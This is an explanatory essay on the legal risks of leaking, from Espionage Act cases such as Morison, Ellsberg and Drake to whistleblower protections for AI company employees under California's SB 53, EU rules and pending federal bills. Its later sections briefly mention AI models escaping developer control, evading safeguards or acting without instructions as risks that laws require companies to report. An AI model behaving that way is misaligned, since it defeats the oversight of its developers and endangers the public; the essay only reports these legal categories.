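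Drake was indicted after he had contact with a newspaper, and the four who had only complained were not charged. The case therefore does not show that the state prosecutes people for complaining internally, though people often cite it for that. The complaint did identify all five as unhappy with the NSA, and when somebody else leaked, that was enough to bring armed agents to their homes. John Crane, a former official in the inspector general's office, has alleged that colleagues there passed Drake's name to the Justice Department. If he is right, the damage goes well beyond Drake. An employee who had watched all this might sensibly conclude that anyone who intends to leak should avoid complaining first, even though the channels are meant to give people an alternative to leaking.

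### What prosecutors must prove

Drake's most serious charges came under section 793 of title 18 of the US Code, the part of the Espionage Act that prosecutors use most often against leakers. Subsection (d) covers people who hold national defence information lawfully, as a cleared analyst does at work, while subsection (e) covers people who hold it without authority, for example because they took it home. Both make it a crime to pass the information wilfully to someone "not entitled to receive it", or to keep it when one has a duty to hand it back. Each count carries up to ten years in prison, and prosecutors can charge each document separately.

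Section 793 does not mention classification, because Congress passed the original Act decades before the modern classification system existed. In 1950 Congress added Section 798, which covers classified information about codes and communications intelligence, which include most of what the NSA produces. Under Section 798, prosecutors must prove that the information was classified and of a kind the section lists, and that the defendant disclosed it knowingly and wilfully. They do not have to prove that it could harm anyone. Prosecutors charged Snowden under both sections and with theft of government property.

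The leading case on section 793 involves an unsympathetic defendant. In July 1984 Samuel Loring Morison, an analyst at a naval intelligence centre in Maryland, took satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier from a colleague's desk. He cut off the borders, which carried the secrecy markings, and posted the pictures to Jane's Defence Weekly, a magazine in London. Its publisher paid him for occasional work, and he wanted a full-time job at the magazine. When investigators questioned him, he denied everything and suggested they talk to two of his colleagues. The investigators found his fingerprint on one of the photographs. He later said he had wanted Americans to know how fast the Soviet navy was growing.

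Morison argued that the Act did not apply to him because Congress had aimed it at spies and he had only leaked to the press. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Morison* (1988). Section 793 forbids delivery to anyone "not entitled to receive" the information and makes no exception for reporters. Section 794 separately punishes delivery to a foreign government, with penalties up to death, so section 793 would add little if it covered only spying. The court also ruled that Morison could not use the First Amendment "as a shield to immunize his act of thievery".

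The judges also approved the trial judge's instructions to the jury. To convict, jurors had to find that the photographs were closely held, meaning not already public, and that releasing them would be "potentially damaging" to the United States or might be useful to an enemy. The judges rejected Morison's argument that the instructions should have said "actual" instead of "potentially". Jurors also had to find that he acted wilfully, with a "bad purpose either to disobey or to disregard the law".

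The bad purpose in that last phrase is the purpose of breaking the law, so a defendant cannot plead good intentions. A person who leaks a document to stop a war, knowing that the law forbids it, has acted wilfully. Morison's trial judge ruled that his motives were irrelevant, as The Washington Post's *Morison Convicted of Spying Stealing Navy Documents* reported.

Courts exclude evidence of public benefit for the same reason. A court admits evidence only if it is relevant to something the prosecution must prove or to a defence that the law recognises. Neither section 793 nor any recognised defence depends on whether the public gained from a disclosure, so a judge will normally exclude the subject before the trial starts. Ellsberg, for example, recalled that when his lawyer asked him at trial why he had copied the Pentagon Papers, the prosecutor objected and the judge stopped Ellsberg from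 answering. Judges have more latitude at sentencing and can consider motive then, but the defendant has already been convicted.

*Implications of our post subpoena world* (2018), an essay prompted by the prosecution of Terry Albury, an FBI agent who gave documents to journalists, objects that the government need only show that a source had "a reason to believe" that disclosure could do harm. Courts have often not required even that for documents and photographs, because they read the phrase as applying only to information passed on in other forms, such as conversation. The prosecution must still persuade a jury that the release was potentially damaging, but this is easy with almost any secret military document.

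Two of the three judges in *Morison* had reservations. J. Harvie Wilkinson tried to reassure the press by stressing how hard it was to prosecute sources, and James Dickson Phillips thought Congress should draft the law more carefully, according to a summary in the CIA's *U.S. V. MORISON*. Wilkinson's reassurance held true for about twenty years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* notes that Morison was the only person convicted under the Espionage Act in the twentieth century for sharing information with the press. Under President Obama alone, the Justice Department prosecuted nine people whom the essay on Albury counts as whistleblowers.

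### The newspaper won, and its source did not

In *New York Times v. United States*, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that the government could not stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. It did not rule on Ellsberg's own conduct, though some people believe it vindicated him. The government carries a heavy burden when it asks for a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance, and the majority held that it had not met that burden with these documents. Different documents might have produced a different result. In 1979 a federal judge did stop a magazine, The Progressive, from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work.

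The ruling left open whether the newspapers had committed a crime. Justice Byron White, who voted for the Times, thought that publishing the papers would damage public interests, and pointed out that the government could still bring criminal charges afterwards. The government had already charged Ellsberg, but it never charged the newspapers.

Alexander Bickel, the law professor who argued the Pentagon Papers case for the New York Times, later defended the resulting arrangement, under which the government may guard its secrets and punish employees who leak them, while the press may usually print what it obtains. "It is a disorderly situation surely," he wrote (quoted in McCraw and Gikow 2013), but he thought any attempt to tidy it up would sacrifice either secrecy or public debate. The arrangement has worked fairly well for newspapers, but their sources take nearly all of the legal risk.

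Ellsberg faced twelve counts, including theft, conspiracy and violations of the Espionage Act, and up to 115 years in prison. Anthony Russo, who had helped him copy the study, stood trial with him from January 1973. In April the court learned that a team working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, looking for material to discredit him. The judge, Matthew Byrne, also disclosed that one of President Nixon's closest aides had asked him during the trial whether he would be interested in becoming director of the FBI. Then the government admitted that the FBI had overheard Ellsberg on a wiretap and that the records were missing. On 11 May Byrne dismissed all the charges and barred a new trial, because the government's misconduct had made a fair one impossible.

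The jury never reached a verdict because the judge dismissed the charges against Ellsberg over government misconduct, including a burglary of his psychiatrist's office. He might well have been convicted if the White House had been less reckless. No court has ever held that he was entitled to leak the papers, so his case is a weak legal precedent for leaking.

### Charges, sentences and time served

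Five of the people in the table below need some introduction. Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military reports and diplomatic cables in 2010. John Kiriakou, a former CIA officer who had spoken publicly about the agency's use of waterboarding, gave a reporter the name of a covert colleague. Reality Winner, an NSA contractor, mailed a news site a report on Russian attempts to hack American election systems. Daniel Hale, a former air force intelligence analyst, gave a reporter documents about drone killings. Teixeira is the airman who posted secrets online for his friends.

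| Person | Main charges | Outcome | Time served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Ellsberg | Espionage Act, theft, conspiracy (1971) | Judge dismissed the case, 1973 | None |
| Samuel Morison | Espionage Act, theft (1984) | Guilty verdict and two-year sentence, 1985; pardon from President Clinton, 2001 | About eight months |
| Thomas Drake | Espionage Act, obstruction, false statements (2010) | Guilty plea to a misdemeanour, 2011; probation | None |
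| Chelsea Manning | Espionage Act, theft, aiding the enemy (court-martial) | Guilty on most charges but not of aiding the enemy, 2013; 35 years, which President Obama commuted in 2017 | About seven years |
| John Kiriakou | Espionage Act, naming a covert officer, false statements (2012) | Guilty plea to naming the officer; 30 months, 2013 | About two years |
| Reality Winner | Espionage Act (2017) | Guilty plea; 63 months, 2018 | About four years |
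| Daniel Hale | Espionage Act, theft (2019) | Guilty plea; 45 months, 2021 | About three years |
| Jack Teixeira | Espionage Act (2023) | Guilty plea; 15 years, 2024 | In custody since April 2023 |
| Edward Snowden | Espionage Act, theft (2013) | No trial | None |

Morison is the only one of the nine who received a verdict from a civilian jury. A military judge tried Manning, and most of the others pleaded guilty, as defendants generally do when the law allows them no defense. American courts have therefore had few chances to reconsider the *Morison* decision, and juries have had almost no chance to show what they think of these disclosures.

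The sentences are only a rough guide to how harmful each disclosure was, and the leaker's rank seems to have mattered at least as much. Winner leaked one report and got more than five years in prison. David Petraeus, a retired general who later ran the CIA, gave his biographer notebooks full of highly classified material and lied to the FBI about it. He pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015 and received two years' probation and a $100,000 fine, whereas Hale went to prison.

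### Prosecutions and pardons in 2025 and 2026

The prosecutions have continued. In June 2025 a judge sentenced Asif Rahman, a CIA analyst, to 37 months for leaking documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran. Three more cases followed in 2026, and all three defendants are presumed innocent unless convicted.

In January a grand jury in Maryland indicted Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor, on five counts of sending classified information to a Washington Post reporter and one of keeping it. Prosecutors said he had told investigators that he was angry about "recent government activity" (Cole, Polantz and Voytek, 2026, *Justice Department charges ex-government contractor with leaking to Washington Post reporter*). Eight days before the indictment, FBI agents had searched the home of the reporter, Hannah Natanson, before dawn and taken her phone and computers. The government has charged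 neither her nor the Post. But a search like this can expose every other source whose messages are on the devices, and it strains Bickel's arrangement more than any prosecution of a source alone.

Courtney Williams, who had worked for Delta Force, a secretive army unit, spoke to a journalist under her own name about sexual harassment and discrimination there. In April prosecutors charged her with four counts under section 793(d), alleging that she had also passed on the unit's tactics and the names of its members, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Army veteran charged under Espionage Act for sharing classified details* (2026). The journalist, Seth Harp, called her a courageous whistleblower. Both descriptions could be accurate. Harassment is not a defence secret, and a source can usually describe it without naming serving soldiers, so much depends on what else the government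 can prove she disclosed.

Sources have become much easier to find since Wilkinson wrote, as the case against Ian Brinksman shows. In 1984 investigators had needed a fingerprint and a typewriter ribbon to find a source. The FBI arrested Brinksman, a CIA contractor, on 23 October. Investigators allege that he read five classified reports outside his duties and passed information to a journalist he was dating, who published it in a newsletter. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), the FBI found at most six people who had visited the newsletter from the government building where he worked. Brinksman was the only one it identified as having opened all five reports and all five newsletter articles.

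Prosecutors also still use the Act against people who deal with foreign states. Nathan Laatsch, who worked in the division of the Defense Intelligence Agency that watches for disloyal insiders, pleaded guilty in August to passing defence information to a foreign government (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*).

Clemency has been rarer. A campaign to pardon Snowden, Hale and Kiriakou was still under way in 2026, Kuzmarov reports in *Edward Snowden, John Kiriakou and Daniel Hale Top List of Whistleblowers*, a partisan account by a supporter of the campaign. President Trump once called Snowden a traitor and later said he would consider pardoning him. On 3 December, Trump signed 63 pardons and commutations. The recipients included drug offenders and people who had broken the Clean Air Act, but the Los Angeles Times' *Trump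 signs 63 pardons and commutations* (2026) mentions no leakers. A pardon would not change the law, just as Clinton's pardon of Morison left the ruling in his case in place.

### How other countries treat the same act

British law is at least as strict. The Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for a member of the intelligence services to disclose anything about their work without authority, and prosecutors do not have to show that the disclosure did damage. David Shayler, a former officer of MI5, the domestic security service, gave documents to a newspaper in 1997 and argued that he had acted in the public interest. In *R v. Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the Act allows no such defence. The court thought this was compatible with freedom of expression because an officer could take a concern to listed officials, or ask permission to publish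 and challenge a refusal in court. A jury then convicted Shayler, and he was sentenced to six months in prison. The Lords' argument is reasonable if those officials listen, but much weaker if the officer's complaint is about them.

In early 2003 Katharine Gun, a translator at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, leaked an American request for help in spying on United Nations delegations before the vote on invading Iraq. She was charged under the Act, admitted the leak and planned to argue necessity, on the grounds that she had acted to prevent deaths in an unlawful war. Her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the invasion. In February 2004 the prosecution offered no evidence, and the case ended. No court ruled on her defence, so her case, like Ellsberg's, is not a legal precedent, although she is sometimes said to have beaten the Act. The Law Commission, which advises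 on law reform in England and Wales, recommended a public interest defence in 2020, but Parliament has not enacted one.

David McBride, an Australian military lawyer, believed that commanders were investigating special forces soldiers too aggressively, for the sake of appearances. After complaining internally, he gave secret documents to the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, whose journalists used them to report on possible unlawful killings of Afghans by special forces. McBride pleaded guilty in November 2023, after the judge ruled that an officer's duty did not allow him to disclose secrets in the public interest. He was sentenced to five years and eight months in prison. The leak was valuable because of a story almost opposite to the one McBride wanted told, which is a reason to judge a disclosure's value separately from the leaker's intentions.

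Canada's secrecy statute provides a public interest defence for people it permanently binds to secrecy. The defendant must have acted to expose a past, ongoing or imminent crime by someone purporting to work for the government. The defendant must also have gone first to a senior official, then to an independent review body, and waited a reasonable time for a response, unless disclosure was necessary to prevent death or grievous injury. If these conditions are met, the court weighs the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy, considering the seriousness of the crime, the harm from the disclosure, and whether the defendant revealed more than necessary. Courts have hardly tested the defence. It would be little help to someone like Ellsberg, since a government can mislead the public about a war without committing a crime.

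The European Court of Human Rights uses a broader test, in cases about the right to free expression. Iacob Guja, who ran the press office of Moldova's chief prosecutor, gave a newspaper two letters that suggested politicians were interfering in criminal cases, and lost his job. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008) the court ruled for him and listed six things to consider:

- whether the person had another effective channel
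- whether the public had an interest in the information
- whether it was authentic
- how much damage the disclosure did
- whether the person acted in good faith
- how severe the punishment was

In 2013 the court applied these criteria to Constantin Bucur, an intelligence officer who had revealed unlawful telephone tapping in Romania, and he also won.

*Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023) involved a private employer. Raphaël Halet worked for PwC, an accounting firm, and gave a journalist sixteen documents about the tax affairs of its multinational clients. A Luxembourg court fined him €1,000, partly because it thought the documents revealed little new. The European court found by twelve votes to five that this violated his rights. It said that the public can have an interest in conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or that raises a matter of serious debate, and that judges must weigh the disclosure's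 benefit against all the harm it does, including harm to third parties. Unlike Canada's rule, this test could cover a serious hazard that involved no crime. But someone deciding whether to disclose has to guess how judges will balance its six factors several years later.

### Benkler's accountability defence

American courts are not bound by any of this, so a public interest defence in the United States would probably have to come from Congress. The best-known proposal is Yochai Benkler's *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014). Benkler, a Harvard law professor, argues that security agencies make serious mistakes like any other large organisation, and that secrecy stops outsiders from correcting them. He sees leaks prompted by conscience as a last safeguard, and argues that a law punishing everyone who leaks for that reason will weaken it.

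Benkler's defence has three conditions. The defendant must have reasonably believed that the disclosure exposed a substantial violation of law, or substantial systemic error, incompetence or malfeasance. The defendant must have taken care to avoid causing imminent and substantial harm that would outweigh the benefit of the disclosure. And the defendant must have given the information to someone likely to bring it before the public. Benkler would make this a general defence to criminal charges, because a prosecutor who could not win under the Espionage Act might otherwise charge the same person with theft.

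Ellsberg would have had a good chance under this test, partly because he kept the volumes on negotiations from the newspapers. The test applies to each disclosure separately, and Snowden would have a much better chance for revealing the Verizon order than for revealing American hacking in China.

The main objection to a public interest defence is that jurors cannot judge harm to security. A foreign analyst may be able to work out the source of a document that looks harmless, and jurors would not know this. To explain the danger, the government might have to reveal further secrets, and some defendants would exploit this by demanding so many secrets that prosecutors gave up. Drake's and Gun's cases both ended in much this way, even though neither had a public interest defence.

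Jurors already make some judgments of this kind, which partly answers the objection. Morison's jury heard witnesses on both sides argue about whether the photographs could damage the United States, and courts have procedures for replacing secret evidence with summaries. Benkler's defence would also require jurors to judge the benefit of a disclosure, and ordinary citizens are as well placed as anyone to say whether they needed to know that a senior official had misled the Senate. The objection is much stronger for a large archive like Snowden's, because no jury could assess tens of thousands of files.

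Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor at Northwestern University, would have judges weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harm, without simply accepting the government's account of that harm. This would answer part of the objection, though judges have usually deferred to officials on such questions. Congress has shown little interest in either version. *The Public Interest Defense* calls real reform a long shot and reports that even narrower bills, which would have protected journalists but left their sources liable, have failed.

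## What the law allows someone inside an AI company to disclose

An AI researcher who leaks an internal test report will usually face a lawsuit and the loss of their job. Prison is unlikely, because the Espionage Act protects information about national defence and most documents inside an AI company contain none. Several statutes with different rules do apply, and a disclosure's legal status depends on who received it, what it contained, whether it pointed to a broken law, and whether any of it belonged to the government. The recipient is often the deciding factor, since American law protects many reports to officials and managers but hardly any to journalists.

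### Contracts and trade secrets

If no special statute protects the researcher, the company can dismiss them, in which case they lose any unvested equity, and can sue them for breach of the confidentiality agreement. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, but an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will do so. A threat may be enough to keep people quiet, and OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements relied on such a threat.

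The company can also sue over trade secrets. A federal court can order the researcher to stop disclosing them and to pay for the company's losses. If the researcher acted wilfully and maliciously, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. The losses could be enormous if a rival copies a training method. They are harder to prove when the researcher discloses a failed safety test, because much of the harm would come from customers learning something true about the company's product.

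Section 1832 of title 18 makes it a federal crime to knowingly take or pass on a trade secret, intending to benefit someone other than the owner economically and intending or knowing that this will injure the owner. The maximum sentence is ten years, or fifteen under section 1831 if the person means to benefit a foreign government. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, under both sections for taking files about the company's AI computing systems while he had ties to Chinese firms. A researcher who gives a newspaper a safety report does not obviously intend anyone's economic benefit, so federal prosecutors would have trouble proving that element. Section 499c of California's Penal Code does not require intent to benefit anyone economically, and a state prosecutor could in principle bring a case.

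The researcher's legal risk also depends on how they got the document. Federal law makes it a crime to "exceed authorised access" to a computer, but the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not commit this crime by misusing files they have permission to open. A researcher who breaks into a colleague's restricted folder might commit it, even if nobody else ever sees the contents.

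In 2016, Congress gave people immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a secret "in confidence" to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A researcher who suspects a violation can therefore show a lawyer the material in confidence before deciding what else to do.

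The immunity does not cover disclosures to a reporter, a nonprofit evaluator or, on its wording, a foreign regulator. It does not excuse breaking into a system to get the document. It also does not protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law, a situation many AI researchers expect to face. Because it only blocks trade secret claims, the company can still fire the person who made the disclosure unless another statute forbids it.

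Securities law may apply if the company has misled investors, for example by telling them that a model is safer than its tests suggest. Employees can report this confidentially to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays for useful reports. It has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025). But the rules exist to protect investors, so they may not cover a hazard that threatens the public but not shareholders.

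### California's two statutes

Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, and LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for their staff. It bars employers from retaliating against any employee who reports a suspected breach of federal, state or local law to a government agency, a supervisor or a colleague with the power to investigate it. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that a breach occurred but does not have to be right.

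California's Section 1102.5 applies even when reporting the problem was part of the employee's job. Ganz and Koch point out that some states leave this unclear, so an employer there can argue that a safety tester who reported a bad result was only doing their job and so isn't protected. California also presumes retaliation if an employer punishes someone within ninety days of a protected report, unless the employer rebuts the presumption.

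Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against staff who breach trade secret confidentiality, so an employee who hands over technical documents may also need the federal immunity. More seriously, it protects only reports of lawbreaking. LawAI imagines a company that finds in testing that a model can, with a little effort, give a terrorist extremely effective help in making a biological weapon. If releasing that model breaks no law, the section does not protect a tester who warns the government.

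California addressed this with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars AI developers from preventing or punishing a disclosure by a "covered employee" who has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. It gives the same protection to reports that the company has violated SB 53.

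The law defines a covered employee narrowly, as someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes a safety tester and probably excludes a product engineer who comes across the tester's report on a shared drive. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that an earlier draft also covered contractors, but that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

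A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The law counts only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

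These limits exclude some hazards that most people would want to hear about. One of LawAI's examples is a model that gives very good guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. LawAI was criticising a draft of SB 53, but the final list also omits conventional explosives. Bullock and Arnold describe a model that outsiders could prompt into carrying out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. A tester who reported it might fail to meet the standard on both counts, because the damage is far below a billion dollars and a human attacker would be directing the model.

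Still, SB 53 helps more people than its definition of a covered employee suggests, because it also gives AI companies new legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, and they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that conceals a bad result on a biological-weapons test by issuing a reassuring public statement may be breaking the law, and under section 1102.5 *any* employee can report that, including the product engineer. A lawyer advising an AI company's employee in California will probably look first for a violated statute and turn to the danger standard only if there isn't one.

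Under SB 53, a covered employee can take a concern to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must update the person who made the report every month on what they are doing about it, and share reports and their responses with their officers and directors at least once a quarter.

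Anonymity may offer little protection here, because the content of a report from a small project team can identify its author. The duty to inform directors is probably more useful, because it makes it harder for them to claim later that they weren't told.

Some other states have looser requirements for protection. Illinois protects anyone who reports in good faith that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety, and the danger doesn't have to fit a listed category of catastrophe. New York has a similar standard. An engineer in either state may have better protection than a colleague in California, though neither Illinois's danger standard nor California's two statutes give employees a general right to go to the press.

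### The European rules

In the European Union, a person can sometimes go to the press and keep legal protection. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce any systemic risks they find and report serious incidents. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the European Commission, opened a channel for anonymous reports in November 2025. The Whistleblower Directive, a 2019 EU law that member states apply through national legislation, has protected people who report breaches of the Act only since 2 August 2026.

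The directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, shareholders and suppliers' staff. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that what they report is true. They can go to the authorities without telling the employer first. The authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and respond on its substance within three months, or six in justified cases. Ganz and Koch recommend similar deadlines for the United States, because they think the main deterrent to reporting is the expectation that nothing will happen.

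A person who goes public keeps protection if they have already reported to the authorities, who took no appropriate action within the time limit. They also keep it if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, that the authorities would not deal with it effectively, or that reporting to them would bring retaliation. If the conditions are met and the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, the person is not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret.

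Member states keep their own rules on classified information, so the directive would not have helped a European Snowden. It also protects only reports of breaches, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule, so a report of danger alone is not covered. That limit matters less in the EU than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers to deal with systemic risks, and a company that ignores one is probably in breach.

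The harder problem is that many of the people who know most about frontier models work in California. They can report to the AI Office in Brussels, but it is unclear how far a European statute protects them if they do. An American court hearing a dispute over their dismissal would probably apply American employment law.

Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, outside the EU. British law has protected disclosures about dangers to health and safety since the late 1990s, including, in limited circumstances, disclosures to the press. It does not protect a disclosure that breaks the Official Secrets Act.

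### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the main federal proposal, would protect warnings about danger in every state but not disclosures to the press. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law in developing or using AI, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no casualty threshold and no list of pathways. It would also protect reports of weak security that could let someone steal an advanced AI system.

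The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, a law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. An AI researcher who took a document to a senator, as Ellsberg did in 1969, would therefore have a claim if the employer retaliated.

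Someone who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, and could take the case to a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back and receive twice the lost pay with interest, compensation, and legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force the person into arbitration.

One of the bill's gaps is that it does not mention equity, a large part of many engineers' pay. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably let a claimant recover it, but they want the statute to settle the point. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues for expanding the current proposals.

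The word "lawful" creates a less obvious gap. The bill protects a "lawful act" of providing information and overrides contracts, but it does not mention trade secret law. The existing trade secret immunity applies only to disclosures about suspected violations of law. If a tester sends a senator a technical report about a danger that breaks no law, the company could argue that disclosing the trade secret was unlawful and that the bill does not apply. A court might well reject this argument because it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by extending the immunity to such reports.

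The bill had not become law by December 2026. U.S. Senate records show that Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, and that it went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets the Senate approve a bill quickly if no senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

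A single objection stops this procedure, so its failure is weak evidence of how many senators oppose a bill. Rand Paul's objection on 16 September stopped a different proposal, which would have required emergency off-switches for AI models, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

The House version had not reached a markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Unless both chambers pass the bill before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Its prospects then may be reasonable, because Ted Lieu, who cosponsors the House version, will join the leadership of a new Democratic majority. Two broader AI proposals from 2026, including a June draft that Semafor's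 *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes, also contain whistleblower provisions.

Federal law protects some civil servants who tell a reporter about an unclassified danger. In 2003 Robert MacLean, an air marshal, told a reporter that his agency was taking marshals off some overnight flights soon after a warning about hijackings. The agency later fired him. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015) the Supreme Court ruled that the federal whistleblower statute could protect him, because the information was not classified and only the agency's regulations had forbidden the disclosure. An engineer at an AI company generally has no such protection for going to a reporter. Ganz and Koch accept that international best practice protects public disclosure of grave dangers, but they do not recommend it for American law because it would be unprecedented there. They may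 be right about private employers, but MacLean's case is a precedent within the federal government.

LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring its staff, and could help dangerous people copy a dangerous capability. This is a reason to treat companies differently and a good argument against protecting *all* public disclosures. It is a weaker argument against the European arrangement, which protects them only if they reveal a breach and meet certain conditions.

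### Where state secrecy already reaches AI companies

The discussion so far assumes that the company owns the information, but this is no longer safe to assume for a growing share of the industry's work. In 2025 the Pentagon signed separate deals with four frontier AI developers, each worth up to $200 million (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on its classified networks. Anthropic was not among them because of a dispute over limits on military use of its models.

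Officials can classify information that a company produces for the government. A report on how a model behaves on a military network may therefore be classified from the start, even though company engineers wrote it. Those engineers need clearances and sign the same lifetime nondisclosure agreement as intelligence analysts.

Employees of defence contractors also have some protection that people in the AI debate tend to overlook. Section 4701 of title 10 forbids defence contractors to retaliate against employees for reporting, among other things, a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" to Congress, an inspector general or certain managers. The section is already law, and its wording is close to that of the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act. An employee of a company with a Pentagon contract could try to use it, though a court might decide that it does not cover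 dangers unrelated to defence work. It also has an exception for work connected to intelligence agencies.

In June 2026, President Trump ordered classified benchmarking of commercial AI models, which extends state secrecy to their testing. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency are among those developing the process. Developers can choose to submit a model up to thirty days before giving it to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that two House members introduced a bill in November that would make NSA review mandatory.

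An evaluation result could fall under the Espionage Act. Suppose NSA analysts test an unreleased model and find that it can break into a kind of system that American forces rely on. The government produced the result, so officials can classify it. The result describes a possible weapon and a weakness in American defences, so a jury would probably agree that it concerns national defence and could cause damage if released. A company engineer who receives it lawfully and passes it to a reporter has done what section 793(d) forbids. Good intentions would not be a defence, for the same reasons that Samuel Morison lost his case. If the engineer copies the result into an internal safety memo, the memo becomes classified too.

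Prosecution would be harder if the company had run the test itself and kept the result internal. Prosecutors could still bring a case, since section 793 does not depend on classification. But courts have required the information to be closely held, generally by the government. In *United States v. Heine* (1945), an appeals court reversed the espionage conviction of a man who had collected facts about American aviation for a German company, because the government had not kept those facts secret. Prosecutors would have a better argument if officials had received the company's result and told the company to restrict access.

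Nuclear weapons design is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts information about it whoever produces it, including a private company. The government relied on the Act when it stopped The Progressive from printing its hydrogen bomb article. A test report that reproduces a model's answers about warhead design could therefore contain restricted information, even if no official has ever seen it.

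The government can also restrict AI technology without classifying it. In June 2026 it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, then lifted them by the end of the month. Wilfully violating export controls is punishable by up to twenty years in prison. While such controls are in force, someone who leaks model weights runs a serious legal risk, much greater than that of someone who reveals that a model failed a safety test.

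### S. 5601 and insider threats

A Senate bill of 29 September 2026, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601), would give the Pentagon a larger role in AI companies' internal security. It would apply to companies that have or seek at least $100 million in defence contracts for AI, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or use a model from a company that did. A June amendment in the House Rules Committee (2026) proposed similar voluntary guidance on insider threats.

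Companies would have to tell the Pentagon how they vet staff, control access to models and guard against insider threats. They would have to report unauthorised access, theft and sabotage, and notify the Pentagon of an acute national security risk within 72 hours. According to Vincent, they would also have to report when a model had evaded its safeguards or acted without instructions, and would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour.

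The bill could make some leaks unnecessary. Much of what companies would have to report to the Pentagon is evidence that an insider might otherwise feel obliged to disclose at the risk of losing their job. The Pentagon would have to pass reports of acute risks to the armed services committees within seven days, but the public would not necessarily learn anything.

The bill could also make leaking more dangerous. A company that found an employee copying safety reports might have to report the copying as unauthorised access, and defence investigators would then investigate the employee. The bill seems aimed at spies and thieves, but an investigator who finds a document missing does not know at first why someone took it, and the Trailblazer case shows how people who had complained lawfully can become suspects. The bill would be better if it stated that a protected disclosure is not an insider-threat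 incident. It was still a proposal in December 2026.

### A project that the government runs

If the government took over a frontier AI project and classified its work, most of the protections described above would stop being useful. An employee could not send a classified report to California's attorney general, who would have no authority to receive it. The trade secret immunity would not help either, because it is no defence to an Espionage Act charge.

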